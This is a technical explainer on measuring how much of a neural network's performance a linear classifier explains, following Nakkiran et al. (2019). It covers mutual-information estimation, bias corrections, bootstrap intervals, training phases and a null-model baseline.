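The "best" linear classifier can mean the one with the lowest logistic loss, the highest accuracy or the highest mutual information. In the example of the square, the classifier with the lowest logistic loss has all its weights at zero and so favors neither label, although a linear classifier can reach 75% accuracy. Marx and colleagues warn that models with nearly the lowest value of a substitute loss, such as logistic loss, can differ substantially from models with nearly the highest accuracy. They use integer programming to search for the most accurate linear classifiers, which takes much more computation than SGD.

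Accuracy and mutual information can conflict when one class is much larger than the other. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) analyses this case. With 900 objects and 100 animals, a classifier that labels everything an object is 90% accurate, but its output has 0 bits of mutual information with the true labels. A classifier that correctly labels 80 of the animals and mislabels 150 objects is 83% accurate, but its output has 0.121 bits. The tasks in Nakkiran et al. (2019) are balanced or nearly balanced, so large conflicts of this kind are less likely. Still, Nakkiran and colleagues define the best linear performance by mutual information while training L with logistic loss, so their L might fall somewhat short of the true maximum.

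L can also fall short because the linear classifier's training stopped too early. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes a linear classifier learning to separate points in two rectangles. Its boundary starts in a random position and turns to match that of a "naive" classifier. It then moves to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical rule that accounts for how the inputs vary together, and finally closer to the optimum. L differs at each stage, even though the classifier is linear throughout.

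Suppose the best linear classifier has 75% accuracy and an undertrained one has 70%. With balanced labels and symmetric errors, I(L;Y) falls from 0.189 to 0.119 bits. T0 then comes earlier, when the network reaches 70%, and μ cannot exceed 0.119 bits at any step. The explained ratio at T0 may still be high, because a half-trained network can resemble a half-trained linear classifier. But a high ratio would be only weak evidence about whether the network goes on to learn the best linear rule.

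### Raw inputs or hidden layers

L receives the raw inputs, such as pixel values, so a high explained ratio means that a linear rule applied to those inputs accounts for the network's success. Many researchers instead train linear classifiers, called linear probes, on the outputs of a network's hidden layers. Probes test whether the network has rearranged the data so that a flat boundary can separate the classes. A reviewer of the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues questioned its novelty, citing earlier work on probes, but accepted their explanation of how the two methods differ.

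Using a probe as L could make the measurement uninformative. The last layer of a binary network is itself a linear classifier applied to the last hidden layer, so a probe on that hidden layer can reproduce the network's labels exactly. The ratio would then be 1 throughout training, no matter how nonlinearly the network's output depends on the pixels.

Fröhlich and colleagues recently compared linear probes trained on true labels with probes trained on the labels the network predicts, as part of GRAPHIC, their method for studying which classes a network confuses. Early in training, the true-label probes are more accurate than the network, since they can extract information that its last layer does not yet use. The probes trained on predicted labels do no better than the network, and at the final layer their accuracy closely follows the network's. The choice of labels matters most early in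 training, which is also when one measures T0.

Fröhlich and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of the training images and scored them on the other 20% and on a separate validation set. They varied the batch size and learning rate and found negligible differences in accuracy. Five random seeds also gave very similar groupings of confused classes. These checks are worth copying, but equal accuracy is not enough for μ, as the square shows, so one also has to compare the labels that different fits give to individual images. A drawback of scoring on the 20% is that the network, unlike the probes, had trained on those images.

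### A procedure

1. Give L the same raw inputs as the network. Train it on the true labels with logistic loss until the loss stops falling.
2. Repeat with other batch sizes, learning rates and random subsets of the training images. The subsets matter because logistic loss can lead every run on the same data to one classifier even when others are just as accurate. Compare the labels on held-out images, and treat large disagreements as a sign of ties.
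3. Find T0 using the best linear performance. Train a second L on the labels that the network at T0 gives to the training images.
4. Compute μ and the explained ratio for both versions of L, on images that neither they nor the network trained on. Where the results differ, report both, with the accuracy of each L.

If the ratio is high only when L is fitted to the network, a linear classifier explains the network's success, but it differs from the one that training on the true labels would find.

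## Estimating the measure from test-set predictions

After training L, the experimenter runs the network on the N test examples at each checkpoint (a training step at which the network is saved) and stores its labels F. The true labels Y and the linear classifier's labels L do not change during training, so the experimenter stores them only once. The rest of the measurement consists of counting the stored labels, which requires neither the images nor the network's weights.

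### Eight counts

In a binary task, each test example falls into one of eight cells, one for each combination of F, L and Y. Nakkiran and colleagues count the examples in each cell, divide by N, and use these frequencies in place of the true probabilities in the definition

I(F;Y|L) = Σ p(f,y,l) log₂ [ p(f,y|l) / (p(f|l) p(y|l)) ].

The sum runs over the eight cells, and an empty cell adds zero. Statisticians call the result the plug-in estimate. It works for unbalanced labels and asymmetric errors, unlike the four-count formula for μ.

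The table gives invented counts for 10,000 test photographs, half of which show animals. The last column gives the uncertainty about Y within each row.

| Network (F) | Linear classifier (L) | Animals | Objects | Total | Uncertainty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | animal | 3,400 | 800 | 4,200 | 0.702 |
| object | animal | 300 | 400 | 700 | 0.985 |
| animal | object | 400 | 500 | 900 | 0.991 |
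| object | object | 900 | 3,300 | 4,200 | 0.750 |

Each classifier is right about 7,500 photographs. Weighting the last column by the row totals gives H(Y|L,F) = 0.768 bits. To get H(Y|L), merge the rows that have the same L. That leaves 3,700 animals and 1,200 objects under "animal", 1,300 animals and 3,800 objects under "object", and an average uncertainty of 0.811 bits. The difference, 0.043 bits, is I(F;Y|L). Merging the rows that have the same F instead gives H(Y|F) = 0.811 bits, so I(F;Y) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. Then

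μ = 0.189 − 0.043 = 0.146 bits,

and the explained ratio is 0.146/0.189 = 0.77.

The sum over cells gives the same I(F;Y|L) but takes more arithmetic. The first cell holds 3,400 photographs, and the ratio inside its logarithm is 1.072, so it contributes 0.034 bits. The other seven terms bring the total to 0.043 bits. The four-count formula would have given μ = 0.148, so the slight asymmetry of the errors hardly changes μ here.

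### Why the estimate runs high

Suppose the network's label truly adds nothing once L is known. Among the photographs that L labels as animals, the network should then answer "animal" equally often for real animals and for objects. In a finite test set the two rates will differ a little by chance. The plug-in formula counts a difference in either direction as information, so chance pushes the estimate up and never below zero. On average the excess is about

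|L| (|F| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where |·| is the number of classes.

The formula builds on one for ordinary mutual information, whose plug-in estimate is too high by about (|F| − 1)(|Y| − 1)/(2N ln 2). Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, derive that term for measuring how much information a cell's response gives about a stimulus, and credit Miller with calculating it in 1955. The conditional version applies the term separately to each group of examples that share a value of L. The bias for a group of n examples has n in place of N, but the group's weight in the average is n/N, so n cancels. Each value of L adds the same amount to the total bias, however many examples it covers.

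The estimate of I(F;Y) is also too high, but by less, so the estimate of μ is too low. With k classes, the shortfall is (k − 1)³/(2N ln 2) bits. The table gives the values of both formulas at N = 10,000.

| Classes | Excess in I(F;Y\|L) | Shortfall in μ | Most that a label can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00014 bits | 0.00007 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.058 bits | 0.053 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 100 | 71 bits | 70 bits | 6.64 bits |

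With two classes, the bias is small enough to ignore. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, shows that whatever the true probabilities, the plug-in entropy of m cells is on average too low by at most ln(1 + (m − 1)/N) nats. For eight cells and 10,000 examples, that is 0.001 bits. The remaining bias also makes the linear classifier appear to explain slightly less than it does, which works against the first claim of Nakkiran and colleagues.

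With 100 classes, 10,000 examples are spread over a million cells. The formula then gives an excess of 71 bits, which is impossible, so the formula no longer applies and the estimate is useless too. *Testing Conditional Independence on Discrete Data using Stochastic Complexity* (Marx and Vreeken, 2019) describes an extreme case in which a variable has 1,000 possible values and the sample has 1,000 examples. Most values will appear about once, so the variable seems to determine the label perfectly even if the two are unrelated.

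Nakkiran and colleagues give two reasons for using only binary tasks. With two classes, their measures "can be more accurately estimated from samples", and linear classifiers are a natural choice of simplest model. They mention preliminary multi-class results that agree with the binary ones but report no figures for them.

### How far one can correct the bias

The obvious remedy is to subtract the expected excess, which is called the Miller–Madow correction when applied to entropy. According to the review *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015), the approximation behind it holds when every possible response occurs many times. But many cells may be impossible, and the data don't show whether an empty cell is impossible or just rare. Panzeri and Treves point out that counting every cell in the formula subtracts too much when some are impossible, while counting only the occupied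 ones subtracts too little when data are scarce.

The bias can also be downward. Paninski attributes the common belief that it is always upward to the assumption that all combinations can occur. If a binary network labelled every possible input correctly, half the combinations of F and Y would be impossible. I(F;Y) would then equal H(Y), and its plug-in estimate would be slightly too low on average.

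*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tests the correction on data from neural networks. When the data filled the cells well, the correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the 0.148-bit spread between random seeds. When the data filled them poorly, it averaged 3.739 bits and produced information values as low as −3.169 bits. This error is easy to detect because information cannot be negative, but the paper warns that three more elaborate corrections "fail silently". Paninski proves that if the number of examples grows too slowly relative to the number of cells, no estimator of entropy converges to the truth for every distribution.

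Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, recommends the correction for samples of up to 200 and finds that it makes little difference for samples of 500 or more. His simulations use tables of at most 12 cells, so the advice suits binary tasks but not a ten-class task with 1,000 cells. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) computes mutual information with both the plug-in estimate, usually corrected, and a different kind of estimator developed by Paninski. Using both is a sensible check when some cells contain few examples.

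### Sampling error

Even an unbiased estimate would vary from one test set to another. I(F;Y) is the average over test examples of log₂[p(y|f)/p(y)], the information that the network's answer gives about that example's label. For a network with 58% accuracy on balanced labels, a right answer counts as +0.214 bits and a wrong one as −0.252 bits. These nearly cancel, leaving an average of 0.0185 bits. The standard error is the standard deviation of the individual values, 0.230 bits, divided by the square root of the number of examples, which gives 0.0023 bits for 10,000 examples.

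The next table shows the same calculation for a network that has just reached the best linear accuracy on each of the three image tasks. The animal task has 8,000 test images because it excludes two of the ten classes.

| Task | Test images | Accuracy | I(F;Y) in bits | Standard error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 87% | 0.443 | 0.009 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | 8,000 | 75% | 0.189 | 0.008 | 4% |
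| CIFAR-10, first five against last five | 10,000 | 58% | 0.0185 | 0.0023 | 12% |

The relative error is much larger very early in training. At 51% accuracy and N = 10,000, I(F;Y) and its standard error are both 0.0003 bits, so an explained ratio computed at that point is meaningless.

The standard error of the ratio also depends on how the errors in μ and I(F;Y) are correlated. Suppose a network and a linear classifier each reach 58% on the alphabetical task. They both classify 4,800 images correctly, both misclassify 3,200, and disagree on 2,000. The explained ratio is then 0.75, and the relative standard errors are 12% for I(F;Y) and 11% for μ. The standard error of the ratio is only about 0.04, because a test set that happens to raise I(F;Y) usually raises μ as well. Treating the two errors as independent would give 0.12. Even with the smaller standard error, the 95% interval is 0.66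 to 0.83, so one run on this task is not enough to tell whether the ratio is 0.70 or 0.80.

### Bootstrap intervals and repeated runs

A paired bootstrap takes care of this dependence without any algebra:

1. Draw N examples from the test set at random, with replacement, keeping the F, L and Y of each example together.
2. Count the eight cells again and compute μ and the explained ratio.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

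For the worked example, a large-sample calculation gives the ratio a standard error of 0.015, so the bootstrap interval should run from about 0.74 to 0.80. A comparison of two checkpoints should use the same set of examples for both in each draw, because the same hard images affect both. If the result depends on T0, each draw should include finding T0 again, because noise in I(F;Y) shifts the step at which the network appears to catch up with L.

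*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for computing confidence intervals across 24 tasks. Reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and other choices. The study did not cover mutual information, so this range is only a rough guide for μ. When there are too few test examples for the number of cells, as can happen on a 100-class task, a narrow bootstrap interval can be badly misleading. Paninski shows that the usual estimates then vary little but remain far from the truth, so standard intervals drastically understate the error.

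The bootstrap holds both classifiers fixed, so it estimates how the result would change with other test images, but not how it would change if one trained the network again. André and colleagues make the same distinction between the uncertainty about one trained model and the variability of a whole learning procedure, which includes random seeds and training sets.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured the second kind of variation by running every experiment 10 times from different random starting weights. The shaded bands in their plots show the standard deviation across runs, which is itself uncertain by about a quarter with only 10 runs, assuming the results follow a bell curve. Each run used the same test set, so the bands can be narrow even if those particular images are unrepresentative. Because averaging over more runs would not remove that error, and a larger test set would not remove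 the differences between runs, it is best to report a bootstrap interval for each run and the spread across runs as two separate figures.

### Testing whether F adds anything at all

The standard test of whether I(F;Y|L) is zero compares how well two descriptions fit the counts. One allows any frequencies in the eight cells, and the other requires conditional independence, meaning that F and Y are independent among examples with the same L. Mnich and Rudnicki (2017), in *All-relevant feature selection using multidimensional filters with exhaustive search*, set this out for a different purpose, finding informative variables in large datasets. By a theorem of Wilks, the quantity

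2N ln 2 × (the plug-in estimate of I(F;Y|L) in bits)

follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples when the true value is zero. The degrees of freedom are (|F| − 1)(|Y| − 1)|L|, which is 2 in the binary case. The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, and dividing 2 by 2N ln 2 gives back the bias of 0.00014 bits.

With two degrees of freedom, the p-value has a simple form. Writing Î for the estimate, it is

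p = 2^(−N·Î).

At N = 10,000, any estimate above 0.00043 bits is significant at the 5% level. In the worked example, Î is 0.043 bits and the p-value is around 10⁻¹³⁰. Mnich and Rudnicki add that the chi-squared approximation needs some examples in every cell, so the test is unreliable for a network whose predictions almost never differ from L's.

A test this sensitive will reject independence even for networks that a linear classifier explains almost completely. Suppose L labels 75% of 10,000 photographs correctly, and the network gives the same label as L on all but 200. The network gets half of those 200 right, so its accuracy is also 75%. A network that disagreed with L at random would get only a quarter of them right, so F carries a little information that L doesn't, 0.0042 bits. This is ten times the threshold, but the explained ratio is 0.98.

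Nakkiran and colleagues' statement that μ is approximately equal to I(F;Y) before T0 must be about how close the two quantities are in size. At T0, at least a fifth of the network's information is still unexplained. On the alphabetical task, a fifth is 0.0037 bits, more than eight times what the test can detect. Conditional independence therefore fails at T0 on all three image tasks, and a p-value would add nothing to the explained ratio and its interval.

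One can also test μ itself against zero using its bootstrap interval, which doesn't require a table of critical values. Mnich and Rudnicki warn against a closely related test based on interaction information, which is μ with the sign reversed. Without synergy, the distribution of interaction information depends on how strongly the two predictors are correlated, so no single table of critical values exists.

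### More than two classes

With 10 classes and 10,000 examples, the plug-in estimate is borderline usable. An excess of 0.058 bits is small if I(F;Y) is 1 bit but large if it is 0.1 bits. The conditional-independence test is also near its limit. Marx and Vreeken cite a recommended minimum of 10 examples per degree of freedom, which comes to 20 examples for two classes, 8,100 for ten and 9.8 million for a hundred. They propose a stricter threshold based on how many bits it takes to describe the data. In simulations with 2,000 examples and up to 20 values per variable, theirs was the only test that worked with the larger numbers of values. Their test helps decide whether F adds anything, but the experimenter still needs to estimate how much.

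One solution is to merge classes, as the two binary CIFAR-10 tasks do. Merging the values of F and Y cannot raise I(F;Y), by the data-processing inequality, which Paninski uses to justify the same step. A merged task therefore gives a lower bound on the network's full information about the labels. A lower bound isn't guaranteed for I(F;Y|L) if one also merges the values of L, because a coarser L may explain less. The choice of groups also matters a great deal, as the gap in linear accuracy between the animal and alphabetical tasks shows, so one should fix the groups before looking at the predictions.

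Alternatively, one can measure each class against the rest. For "cat", this means reducing F, L and Y to cat or not-cat and counting the examples in each of the eight cells. The bias is again small, as in the binary case, and the results show which classes the linear classifier explains. But the labels are unbalanced. Their entropy is 0.469 bits for a class that makes up a tenth of the examples and 0.081 bits for one that makes up a hundredth, and in the second case a test set of 10,000 might contain only 100 positive examples. The values for different classes also overlap, so their sum is not the μ of the full task.

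The third option replaces counting with prediction. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a chosen family V of models that output probabilities. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average value of −log₂(probability assigned to the true label) that any model in V can reach when given X. Hewitt and colleagues (2021) extend this to information beyond a baseline in *Conditional probing*. With the linear classifier as the baseline, the unexplained part becomes

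I_V(F→Y|L) = H_V(Y|L) − H_V(Y|L,F).

L and F can be the two classifiers' full lists of class probabilities instead of single labels. We can then estimate the unexplained information by training two small models, such as logistic regressions, on one part of the held-out images. The first predicts Y from the linear classifier's probabilities, and the second also uses the network's probabilities. The estimate is how much lower the second model's average loss is on the other part of the held-out images.

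For ten classes, a logistic regression on both lists has 210 weights, compared with 1,000 cells to fill. For a hundred classes it has 20,100 weights, which is still a lot for 10,000 images but far fewer than a million cells. However, the result depends on the choice of V, and overfitting can make the estimate negative. This method also measures a somewhat different quantity because it takes each classifier's confidence into account, so an explained ratio computed this way is not directly comparable with the ratios from 2019.

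## What the curves show as training proceeds

In the main 2019 experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues tracked μ while training two kinds of network. For the three image tasks they used a convolutional network, which applies the same small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. It has four convolutional layers of 32 filters, each 3 by 3, followed by two ordinary layers of 2,000 units and a single output unit. For the artificial sinusoid task they used a multilayer perceptron, which has only ordinary layers, here two of 256 units.

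The convolutional network is far more flexible than a linear classifier. It has 4 million weights between its two largest layers alone, while a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has 3,073 parameters.

Training started from Xavier initialisation, which draws each weight at random from a range around zero that is narrower for layers with more connections. The learning rate, which scales each SGD step, was 0.001 for the convolutional network and 0.01 for the perceptron. Their batches held 64 and 32 examples, respectively. Nakkiran and colleagues kept the steps small to see the early part of training in more detail. They used no dropout or weight decay, two common safeguards against overfitting, and repeated each run 10 times. They say other architectures and settings gave consistent results.

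The plots cover about 48 epochs for MNIST, 280 for the animal task, 90 for the alphabetical task and 24 for the sinusoid. With 40,000 training images in batches of 64, the 280 epochs on the animal task come to about 175,000 steps. A horizontal line in each plot marks the performance of the best linear classifier, and T0 is the point where the network's test performance crosses it.

### The claims in terms of μ

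The first claim now has an exact form. There is a linear classifier L and a step T0 such that

μ ≈ I(F_t;Y) for every t ≤ T0, and I(F_t;Y) ≈ I(L;Y) at t = T0.

The second claim is that

μ ≈ I(L;Y) for t > T0,

and that μ does not shrink significantly even if training continues until the network fits the whole training set.

The same linear classifier L has to explain the network's performance at every step up to T0. Choosing a new classifier at each checkpoint would make the claim much weaker, because the network could move from one linear rule to another and still count as explained throughout.

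After T0, the network outperforms the best linear classifier, so its predictions on the data must differ from those of every linear classifier, and it must have learned something nonlinear. Before T0, the network could improve through linear or nonlinear learning, and only an experiment can show which occurs.

Nakkiran and colleagues report that the curves support both claims on all four tasks. Up to T0, μ stays close to I(F_t;Y). After that, μ levels off around I(L;Y) while I(F_t;Y) keeps rising. They describe the separation as "relatively clean (though not perfect)".

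However, the start of each plot is weak evidence that the linear classifier explains the network's performance. A network with 60% accuracy has only 0.029 bits of information about the labels. That is about 4% of the plot's height on the animal task, where the marked scale runs to 0.7 bits, so μ and I(F_t;Y) would look close together even if the linear classifier explained little. The comparison becomes informative as the network approaches T0, where the explained ratios were between 0.74 and 0.80. This fits "most" of the performance better than "almost all".

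### Three phases

Nakkiran and colleagues divide training into three phases and summarise how each quantity moves.

| Quantity | First phase (up to T0) | Middle phase | Overfitting phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | rises | rises | rises |
| Test accuracy | rises | rises | flat |
| I(F_t;Y) | rises | rises | flat |
| μ | rises with I(F_t;Y) | flat, near I(L;Y) | flat |
| I(F_t;Y\|L) | near 0 | rises | flat |
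| I(L;Y\|F_t) | falls | near 0 | near 0 |

The last three rows are not separate discoveries. By the definition of μ,

I(F_t;Y|L) = I(F_t;Y) − μ and I(L;Y|F_t) = I(L;Y) − μ.

I(L;Y) is constant, so the curves for I(F_t;Y) and μ determine the other two. The last row is still useful because it shows how much information the linear classifier's output adds about Y when the network's output is already known. For an untrained network that guesses at random, this equals I(L;Y), which is 0.189 bits on the animal task. It falls as the network learns the information that L provides.

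At T0, I(F_t;Y) equals I(L;Y), so the two conditional quantities must also be equal. Suppose the explained ratio on the animal task is 0.80 at that point. Then the network and L each have 0.038 bits of information about the label that the other lacks, so the network matches the linear classifier's score before it has learned everything the classifier provides. μ is 0.151 bits at T0 and must keep rising to reach a plateau near 0.189. The boundary between the phases is therefore less sharp than the table suggests. Early in the middle phase, the network would still be catching up with L on some photographs while overtaking it on others.

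In the middle phase, the linear classifier does not explain most of the network's gain. If the network goes from 75% to 90% accuracy, I(F_t;Y) rises from 0.189 to 0.531 bits, and μ can account for at most 0.038 bits of that 0.342-bit increase. The conference slides by Nakkiran and colleagues describe this as a nonlinear phase in which the network "retains linear component".

The overfitting phase begins when test accuracy stops improving while training accuracy keeps rising. The network is then fitting details of individual training images that don't carry over to new ones. The flat curves indicate that this does not damage the rule it learned earlier.

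The plots for the two CIFAR-10 tasks support retention over long training, but they don't show when, or whether, the network fits every training image. A network that labels every training image correctly has 1 bit of information about the training labels, but the marks on the scale stop at 0.7 bits for the animal task and at 0.10 bits, or about 68% accuracy, for the alphabetical one. The scale on the sinusoid plot does reach 1 bit.

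### What a different learner would have shown

Nakkiran and colleagues stress that an algorithm can raise test accuracy without producing this pattern. If it learned linear and nonlinear regularities at the same time, I(F_t;Y|L) would grow from the start, and μ would fall behind I(F_t;Y) well before T0. In an extreme case, a network could reach 65% accuracy on the animal task with errors unrelated to the linear classifier's. It would then have 0.066 bits of information about the labels, of which μ would account for only 0.016.

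Another learner could begin with the linear rule, later replace it, and still have the same accuracy curve as the one in the experiment, rising from 75% at T0 to 90%. But if all its remaining errors at 90% were on photographs that L gets right, μ would have dropped from 0.151 bits at T0 to 0.022 bits.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues, one reviewer asked for the same curves in settings where the pattern should break down. The reviewer suggested three: a bad set of starting weights, a non-standard parameterisation of the network, and a small regularisation term that rewards large weights, to cancel any implicit bias of SGD towards small ones. All the curves in the main experiment come from ordinary SGD runs. They show that the pattern occurs in those runs, but the contrast with other learners is based on an argument about how μ would behave, not on measurements.

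### How to read a plateau in μ

Nakkiran and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that the network doesn't forget the linear classifier. We can test this reading with the four-count formula for μ. If the network is 90% accurate on 1,000 examples and L is 75% accurate, we can vary how many of L's 750 correct answers the network gets wrong. The values are calculations that assume balanced labels and symmetric errors.

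| L's correct answers that the network gets wrong | a | b | c | d | μ | Share of the 0.189-bit ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.164 | 87% |
| 19 | 0.731 | 0.169 | 0.019 | 0.081 | 0.189 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.165 | 88% |
| 75 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.119 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.650 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.022 | 12% |

The first row is the network from the earlier 90% comparison, which is right on every photograph that L gets right but still falls short of the ceiling. To reach the ceiling, a network has to get about 19 of those photographs wrong, which makes it equally reliable whether or not L agrees with it. The second row shows such a network. It disagrees with L on about 188 photographs and is right on 90% of them, the same as its overall rate. L is right on the remaining 19.

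μ is also almost the same for a network that gets none of L's correct answers wrong and for one that gets 50 wrong. A plateau at 87% or 88% of the ceiling could mean either. What a high plateau does rule out is forgetting on a large scale, as in the bottom row.

High accuracy also pushes μ towards the ceiling, regardless of how the network reached that accuracy. A perfect network has μ = I(L;Y) exactly, because L adds no information to the true label. In the 75-error row, the network's errors are independent of L's, yet μ is already 63% of the ceiling. At 95% accuracy, independent errors would give 80%. On MNIST, where L is 87% accurate, a network with 97% accuracy and independent errors would also reach 87% of its ceiling without having retained anything specific to L.

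The alphabetical task is a better test of retention for this reason. At 68% accuracy, the top of the marked scale, a network with independent errors would have a μ of only 13% of I(L;Y). Nakkiran and colleagues also fitted L to the network as it was at T0 on this task. This helps L match the network at that step but not later, so μ could easily have declined as the network changed. A plateau in μ on this task is hard to explain unless the network keeps much of what it shared with L.

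The experimenter can check retention directly with the labels already in hand. The fraction a/(a + c) is the share of L's correct answers that the network also gets right. It is 1 in the first row of the table and 0.93 in the third, although μ is nearly the same in both. Neither number measures whether the network gets the same photographs right from one checkpoint to the next, because it could lose 30 and gain 30 others with no change in the totals. To measure that, one can take the test examples that both L and the network got right at T0 and count how many the network still gets right at the end.

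### Was linear-first learning new?

The NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about how much of this was original. One called the description of a linear and a "post-linear" regime novel. The reviewer who had questioned the measure thought the main claim followed from earlier work on frequencies. One can write a function as a sum of waves, where the low-frequency waves give its broad shape and the high-frequency waves give its fine detail. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), one of the works the reviewer named, a six-layer network learned a sum of ten waves from 200 sample points. It fitted the lower-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as large as the lowest. The reviewer reasoned that if networks in general learn low frequencies first, they must start out similar to a linear model.

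After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer withdrew part of this criticism and accepted that the frequency analysis does not, strictly speaking, explain the observations. The reviewer still doubted the paper's originality and said this mattered because its theoretical contribution was limited. As further evidence, the reviewer cited a figure in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (Xu, Zhang and Xiao, 2018).

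Xu and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one on 10,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because the Fourier transform, the standard way to split a function into waves, is impractical in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, they reduced each image to its position along the direction in which the training images vary most. They split both the true labels and the network's outputs into waves along this direction, and computed the relative error at each of the main frequencies at intervals during training. For both networks and both datasets, the error shrank first at the low frequencies.

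This is evidence of simple-first learning on the same image collections, a year before the NeurIPS paper. The reviewer inferred from it that a nearly linear model exists at the beginning of training. That follows only if the data span a small part of the slowest wave's cycle, since a short piece of the wave is almost straight. Suppose that along some line the lowest quarter of the photographs show objects, the middle half animals and the top quarter objects again. A single slow wave separates the classes perfectly, but the best single cut gets only 75% right. A network that learned the slow wave first would soon beat the linear classifier, and once it labelled every photograph correctly, its explained ratio would be 0.31.

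The figure also concerns only one direction out of 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, and a function that varies slowly along it may vary in any way along the others. μ doesn't have this limitation, because computing it requires only eight counts, regardless of how many numbers describe an input. Nakkiran and colleagues list this as an advantage of their approach.

The area chair for the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues took a middle position, acknowledging "folklore knowledge" that SGD leans towards approximately linear models but crediting the paper with formalising it well.

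Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) date the idea earlier than the reviewer did. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, they write that theorists had shown from 1992 onwards that two-layer networks learn linear functions before more complex ones. They cite the 2019 paper as the experimental confirmation for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and list the bias towards low frequencies separately.

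Refinetti and colleagues also tested another kind of simplicity, that of the training data. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, then trained it again from the same starting weights on artificial images. They drew the images for each class from a Gaussian distribution that matched the real images of that class only in their average and in how pairs of pixel values vary together. The two networks had the same accuracy on real test images for about the first 50 steps. With two more realistic sets of artificial images, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

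This fits with the first claim, since averages and pairwise variation are enough to build a good linear classifier. They are also enough to build a curved boundary, so the match over those 50 steps does not show that the network was linear. A network can also compute a linear function while using more than simple statistics. In the earlier example from Refinetti and colleagues, the linear classifier that learned to separate two rectangles came to depend on more complicated statistics of the data as training went on. μ would not necessarily reflect that change. If L labels every example correctly, as the best linear classifier does on the rectangles, the classifier in training can add nothing to it, and the explained ratio is 1 whenever that classifier does better than chance.

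## Comparing the result with a chance baseline

On the animal task, the explained ratio at T0 is 0.80. Part of that would remain even if the network and the linear classifier had only their accuracy in common. Two classifiers that are usually right usually give the same label, so knowing one label provides much of the information in the other. Two perfect classifiers have an explained ratio of 1, however differently they work. To judge 0.80, we need to know what ratio a classifier with unrelated errors would give.

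### The null model

Nakkiran and colleagues get this figure by replacing L with an artificial classifier L̃, their null model. For each test image, L̃ returns the true label with probability p and otherwise picks a label at random. The random pick is right half the time, so the accuracy of L̃ is

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

The baseline uses the value of p for which I(L̃;Y) = I(L;Y). If L has the same error rate on both classes, this gives L̃ the same accuracy as L, so p is 0.5 when L is 75% accurate and 0.74 when L is 87% accurate.

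L̃ is useful as a baseline because its errors fall on images at random, so it is as likely to mislabel a sharp photograph of a horse as a blurred one of a bird. It can't classify new photographs, because it needs their true labels. The table gives the explained ratios at T0 that Nakkiran and colleagues report in their appendix.

| Task | Linear classifier | Null model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
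| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first five against last five | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| High-dimensional sinusoid | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The linear classifier explains much more than the null model on all four tasks. However, the paper's main text reports 0.80 and 0.31 for the alphabetical task (first five classes against last five), not the animal task. The conference version has the same mismatch. A short calculation shows which task the figures belong to.

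### The null ratio as a function of accuracy

At T0 the network and L̃ have the same accuracy, α, assuming balanced labels and symmetric errors. Their errors are independent, so both are right on a fraction a = α² of the examples and both are wrong on d = (1 − α)². Only the network is right on α(1 − α), and only L̃ on another α(1 − α). Putting these into the four-count formula for μ and dividing by I(F;Y) gives

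null ratio = [1 − h(α² + (1 − α)²)] / [1 − h(α)].

At 75% accuracy, the formula gives 0.24, the value found earlier for independent errors. It is approximately p², which is 0.25 here. The exact ratio never exceeds p², even if the network's errors are asymmetric. The next table compares the formula with the reported values. The last column lists the accuracy at which the formula would give the reported value.

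| Task | Accuracy of L | Null ratio, calculated | Null ratio, reported | Accuracy implied by the reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 87% |
| Animals against objects | 75% | 0.24 | 0.31 | 78% |
| First five against last five | 58% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 57% |
| Sinusoid | 80% | 0.34 | 0.27 | 76% |

A null model with 58% accuracy cannot have a ratio near 0.31, so the main text almost certainly names the wrong task. The values in the appendix table closely match the formula for MNIST and the alphabetical task.

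The other two rows do not fit. Rounding the published accuracies to a whole percent shifts the calculated ratio by only about 0.01, and sampling error on 8,000 test images adds about 0.02 on the animal task, which is too little to explain the mismatch. If L made one kind of error much more often than the other, it would carry more information than its accuracy suggests, and a null model matched to it would have a higher ratio. That might explain the animal task, but it would widen the gap on the sinusoid task. The implied accuracy of 76% on the sinusoid task is close to 77%, the best linear accuracy when w′ is very long, so the L used for the table may have been less accurate than the stated 80%. The cause of both discrepancies remains unknown.

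### Comparing ratios across tasks

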